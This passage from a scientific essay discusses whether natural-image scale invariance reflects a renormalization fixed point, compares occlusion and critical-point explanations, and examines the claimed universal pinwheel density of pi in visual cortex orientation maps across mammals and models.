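over about two and a half factors of ten in spatial frequency $k$. In an idealized image with this spectrum, the correlation between two points falls only as the distance to the power −0.19. The variance of a block average then falls as $N^{-0.19}$, so going from single pixels to blocks of 32 × 32 still leaves about half of it. For independent pixels, less than a thousandth would remain.

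Simple dimensional analysis would give $\eta=0$. *Thermodynamics of natural images* (2008) points out that systems at a critical point often depart from such simple exponents. *Pattern theory* describes natural images as a renormalization fixed point, meaning that block averaging leaves their whole probability distribution unchanged. If so, this fixed point keeps the higher-order structure that repeated addition erases and that an RG account of edge detectors needs.

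But a fixed point alone does not establish universality. The contrast histogram already had its final shape at the level of single pixels, so Ruderman and Bialek's measurements don't show a flow towards the fixed point. Showing one would require image collections that differ at fine scales and become more alike under averaging. Estimates of $\eta$ also vary considerably, whereas systems in one universality class share their exponents.

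A few simple statistics can also stay the same while the full distribution changes. *Mixtures of Conditional Gaussian Scale Mixtures Applied to Multiscale Image Representations* estimates how much information each pixel shares with the others in van Hateren's photographs. This quantity would be the same at every scale if the photographs were exactly scale-invariant, but it fell steadily as the scale grew. The paper calls the photographs "not very scale-invariant", though it notes that using a slightly different model at the largest scale may have contributed to the fall.

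### Occluding objects or a critical point

Ruderman proposed in 1997 that the scaling comes from the sizes of objects. In this account, an image is a collage of statistically independent objects whose sizes follow a power law. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and have similar brightness, while distant pixels share an object only if it is large. The distribution of object sizes therefore determines how the correlation between pixels' brightness falls with distance. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) still gives this explanation.

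*Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010) describes the dead leaves model as an infinitely deep stack of flat objects at random positions, each of which hides whatever lies behind it. If the number of objects with a radius near $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$, strict scale invariance corresponds to $\alpha=3$, according to the paper *The dead leaves model*. Then there are four times as many objects with radii between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, but the smaller objects have on average a quarter of the area. The objects in each doubling of radius therefore have the same total area, and magnifying the picture does not change its statistics. The model also needs a smallest object size, because otherwise tiny objects would hide everything else.

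Ordinary geometry can produce this distribution. If trees of equal size are spread evenly over flat ground, four times as many stand between 10 and 20 metres from the camera as between 5 and 10 metres, and they look half as large.

Saremi and Sejnowski prefer to compare natural images with phase transitions. They write each pixel's brightness as a binary number, which turns a greyscale photograph into a stack of black-and-white images, one for each digit. In 2013 they reported that the layers for large differences in brightness look ordered, like a cold magnet, and the layers for small differences look disordered, like a hot one. One layer in between had long-range correlations similar to those of the two-dimensional Ising model at its critical temperature. In *Correlated Percolation, Fractal Structures, and Scale-Invariant Distribution of Clusters in Natural Images* (2015), they found clusters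 in such binary images that resemble those at a percolation threshold.

Occlusion seems the better starting explanation. A magnet becomes scale-invariant only when something tunes its temperature, and nobody has identified a comparable tuning mechanism for a forest scene. The order of the layers is also unsurprising. The first binary digit separates large bright and dark regions, while the last records differences of a single grey level, which look like noise, so some layer has to lie between these extremes. The critical clusters may be real, but overlapping objects of many sizes could produce them. Occlusion also accounts for the non-Gaussian histograms, because *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* derives their heavy tails from the scale invariance of the objects.

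### A renormalization group built from wavelets

An RG analysis of images should specify how structure at one scale depends on structure at the next. *Wavelet Conditional Renormalization Group* (Marchand, Ozawa and colleagues, 2022) does this by keeping the detail that each averaging step removes. In the simplest version, each block of 2 × 2 pixels becomes four numbers: the average and the left-right, top-bottom and diagonal differences. If the top two pixels are 9 and the bottom two are 1, the average is 5, the top-bottom difference is 8 and the other two differences are 0. The averages form the coarse image $\varphi_j$, and the differences form the wavelet fields $\bar\varphi_j$.

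Repeating the step over $J$ scales splits the probability of the original image $\varphi_0$ into a product,

$$p_0(\varphi_0)=\alpha\,p_J(\varphi_J)\prod_{j=1}^{J}\bar p_j(\bar\varphi_j\mid\varphi_j),$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. Each factor in the product is a rule for adding detail to a coarser image. To generate a new image, a program draws a small coarse one from $p_J$ and then applies the rules in turn, doubling the resolution each time. At a critical point the rule is the same at every scale, which is how a fixed point appears in this method. The coarse image has long-range correlations there but the wavelet fields have only short-range ones, so the rules are easy to estimate from examples.

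Marchand and colleagues tested the method on Gaussian fields, a standard model of magnets and simulated maps of dark matter. The dark matter maps have long-range interactions and heavy-tailed distributions, so the method can handle much more than Gaussian structure. Marchand and colleagues also propose it as a framework for analysing convolutional networks, which are so complex that most earlier comparisons with RG have not been mathematically explicit.

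The method cannot explain why networks learn oriented filters, though, because it starts with them. In two dimensions, the wavelet transform always applies three filters, each computing a difference with its own orientation, even if the images are noise with no edges.

### Similar filters at many sizes

When images are scale-invariant, magnifying them leaves their statistics unchanged, so a magnified copy of a useful filter is just as useful, apart from limits set by noise and the pixel grid. A system therefore has good reason to repeat one filter at several sizes. The copies have the same number of stripes and the same bandwidth in octaves. Loxley's result that filter size and stripe spacing increase together fits this prediction.

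The argument allows the number of filters to vary with size. Filters twice as wide and tall need only a quarter as many positions to cover an image, so in a code that covers the image once at each octave, about three quarters of the filters belong to the finest octave. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf suspected that their ICA filters clustered near the limit of the pixel grid because the time dimension was missing, but this uneven distribution may also be part of the reason.

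Scale invariance also does not determine the filters' shape, since magnifying a spot produces another spot. *Pattern theory* gives the clearest counterexample, a Gaussian field that is exactly scale-invariant. Its samples look like clouds and have no edges, and they would give ICA no basis for choosing one whitening rotation over another.

Adding heavy tails is also not enough to produce oriented filters. Ruderman and Bialek found that almost any local filter that ignores uniform brightness, including a round centre-surround one, gave exponentially distributed responses on their photographs. When they subtracted the local mean from each pixel's contrast and divided by the local standard deviation, the result was nearly Gaussian. Most of the heavy tails therefore come from variation in contrast across a scene, which has no particular orientation. Oriented filters require boundaries between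 objects, which the dead leaves model creates through occlusion.

If an RG fixed point describes natural images, it helps explain why photographs from different places share statistics. The shared-constraints explanation is still needed to account for why different networks learn similar filters from those statistics.

### Pinwheels and the number π

The universal constant proposed for the cortex concerns how V1 neurons are arranged. In cats, ferrets and primates, neurons directly above and below one another prefer similar orientations. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* describes how optical imaging showed that the preference changes smoothly along the cortical surface, except at points called pinwheels, where all orientations meet. Along a small circle around a pinwheel, the preferred orientation rotates by 180 degrees, either clockwise or counterclockwise.

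Each orientation recurs at a typical distance $\Lambda$, the map's period, which is about 1.1 mm in cats. Multiplying the number of pinwheels per unit of area by $\Lambda^2$ gives a density that does not depend on the size of the cortex. In 2010 a team led by Matthias Kaschube and Fred Wolf reported that this density is close to π in ferrets, tree shrews and galagos, which are small nocturnal primates. *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture* reports that the species differ by a few percent at most and that several other measures of the layout also agree, including the distances between neighbouring pinwheels and how much the number of pinwheels varies from region to region. Cats later turned out to have nearly the same density, 3.09.

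These animals' lineages split early in the history of placental mammals, and *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture* concludes that the layout probably evolved independently in carnivores and in the group that includes primates.

*Self-Organization and the Selection of Pinwheel Density in Visual Cortical Development* (Kaschube, Schnabel and Wolf, 2008) proposed a theory in which interactions between neurons organize the orientation map during development. Its models share symmetries that make all places and orientations in the map equivalent, and they include long-range interactions. They predict a pinwheel density near π whatever the cellular details. Some other models produce regular crystals of pinwheels, unlike the irregular layouts in real cortex. Like a universality class in physics, the theory identifies which properties matter and predicts a number,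 but it sorts models by their symmetries and the range of their interactions, without coarse-graining them.

The number itself can also come from chance. If $\theta$ is the preferred orientation at a point, let the complex number $z=|z|e^{2i\theta}$ represent it, so that pinwheels are the points where $z=0$. Suppose that $z$ is the sum of many waves with random directions and phases. The central limit theorem then makes $z$ Gaussian, and its zeros have an average density of

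$$\frac{\langle k^2\rangle}{4\pi},$$

where $k$ is $2\pi$ divided by a wave's length. If every wave has length $\Lambda$, this equals $\pi/\Lambda^2$, which is exactly the universal value. If the lengths vary, the density rises. For example, with a spread in $k$ of 30% around its mean, it would be 3.42. A density of π is therefore evidence against a purely random map only to the extent that the spacing in real maps varies. The other layout measures matter for this reason, because a theory has to match all of them at once.

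Wallabies are an interesting test because marsupials separated from placental mammals much earlier. *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* reports that wallabies have pinwheels, with a mean density of 2.62 and a standard deviation of 0.40 across six measurements. The 95% confidence interval for the mean, about 2.2 to 3.0, narrowly excludes π. This is a problem for the claim of universality, but six measurements are too few to refute it.

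### Body size and the missing maps of rodents

Meng, Tanaka and Poon (2012) challenged the claim in *Comment on "Universality in the evolution of orientation columns in the visual cortex"*. The claim's defenders summarized the challenge as a conjecture that pinwheel density scales with body and brain size. Keil, Kaschube and colleagues (2012) replied in *Response to comment on "universality in the evolution of orientation columns in the visual cortex"* that their data covered a 40-fold range of body sizes and did not support this. That range is wide enough to reveal even a weak dependence. If density grew as the tenth root of body size, it would increase by 45% across the range.

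Rodents and rabbits have no such maps, which is a more serious limit on universality. Their V1 neurons prefer particular orientations, but neighbours often prefer different ones, an arrangement known as salt-and-pepper. Rodents are closer relatives of primates than carnivores are, so a shared ancestor alone can't easily explain which species have maps.

One suggestion was that small brains have no room or no need for a map. Schmidt and Wolf (2021), in *Punctuated evolution of visual cortical circuits*, tested this idea and several others against two unusual animals: the agouti, a large rodent active by day, and the mouse lemur, one of the smallest primates. Wolf is also a proponent of the universal density.

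| | Mouse lemur | Agouti |
|---|---|---|
| Area of V1 | 48 mm² | 320 mm² |
| Area of V1 divided by area of retina | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Density of retinal ganglion cells, centre divided by periphery | 22 | 2.9 |
| Orientation map | pinwheels | salt-and-pepper |

The agouti has almost seven times as much V1 as the mouse lemur, but only the lemur has an orientation map. The agouti also has at least as many V1 neurons as some species with maps, which counts against models in which pinwheels appear once there are enough neurons. The ratio of cortex to retina doesn't explain the difference either, because it would predict a map for the agouti and none for the lemur. Ibbotson and Jung (2020), in *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex*, proposed the ratio of central to peripheral ganglion cells, which is consistent with the comparison. But Schmidt and Wolf point out that related species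 have similar retinas, so this ratio's link to maps may only reflect shared ancestry.

Other explanations rely on the input to the cortex. SUNY Optometry's *How brains form visual maps* describes a theory that attributes the differences between species to how densely the neurons' inputs sample visual space. In *Emergent Orientation Maps*, Zhong (2025) built a network of spiking neurons with a Hebbian learning rule and gave it the physiological parameters of rodents, cats or primates. In a similar model, increasing the overlap between the image regions that provide input to neighbouring neurons turned a salt-and-pepper layout into pinwheels. This would mean that a measurable difference in wiring causes the two layouts.

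A defender of universality can say that rodents belong to a different universality class, but this needs independent evidence. That evidence could come from long-range connections in the cortex, because the 2008 theory depends on long-range interactions between neurons. Schmidt and Wolf propose studying the connections within rodent cortex. If agoutis turned out to have the same long-range connections as mouse lemurs, the theory would not easily explain why only the lemurs have pinwheels.

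### New maps in flies and in models

*Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) modelled a fruit fly's visual neurons from a map of their connections, smoothed the neurons' preferred orientations over space and found pinwheel-like points. The paper describes this degree of spatial order as previously unreported in invertebrates.

However, smoothing alone can create pinwheels. If one gives every neuron a random orientation and averages with a Gaussian window of width $s$, the formula for random waves predicts $1/(4\pi s^2)$ pinwheels per unit area, or about eight in a square with sides of $10s$. Shuffling the neurons' orientations before smoothing would show how many of the fly's pinwheels come from the smoothing.

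*Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026) uses a trained network to model MT, a cortical area that processes motion. The paper assumes a density of π pinwheels per square period in MT and combines it with a period of 0.8 mm, measured in owl monkeys, to get a target of 4.9 pinwheels per square millimetre. Because the target already assumes the universal value of π, a match between the model and the target can't confirm that value for MT.

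The measured pinwheel density also depends on how pinwheels are counted. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* studies networks whose units lie on a simulated cortical sheet, and finds pinwheels by adding up the changes in preferred orientation around each unit. Noise can produce several apparent pinwheels close together, so the analysis keeps only the strongest one in each neighbourhood. Counting choices like these can easily change the density by more than the few percent by which the mammals differ.

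### Arrangement and tuning

Even a well-established pinwheel density of π would do little to explain why neurons have Gabor-like filters. Moving the neurons of a ferret's V1 to random positions, with all their connections intact, would destroy every pinwheel without changing any filter. Turning every neuron's preferred orientation by 30 degrees would change the filters, but the pinwheels would stay where they were.

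Animals can also have oriented filters without orientation maps. Schmidt and Wolf list mammals, birds, reptiles and fish among the animals with localized, oriented, band-pass receptive fields, and many of these animals have no known map. Agouti neurons are only slightly less selective for orientation than those of cats. The filters are thus more widespread than the maps, and the process that produces the filters doesn't require a map.

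The separation is not complete. When the stripes of a grating become twice as fine, neurons in rodent V1 shift their preferred orientation by about 30 degrees, while those in cats do not. In one model, rodent neurons shift because they combine inputs with randomly mixed orientations, whereas cat neurons combine inputs with similar ones. The layout may therefore affect how stable a neuron's tuning is, although neurons become selective for orientation with either layout.

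Visual experience also affects tuning and layout differently. Rearing animals among stripes changes how many neurons prefer each orientation, but Schmidt and Wolf note that the columns remain, probably because they begin to form before birth.

Ordinary image networks have no counterpart to a pinwheel, because the filters in a standard convolutional layer have no positions relative to one another. Swapping any two filters, along with their connections to the next layer, leaves the network's output unchanged.
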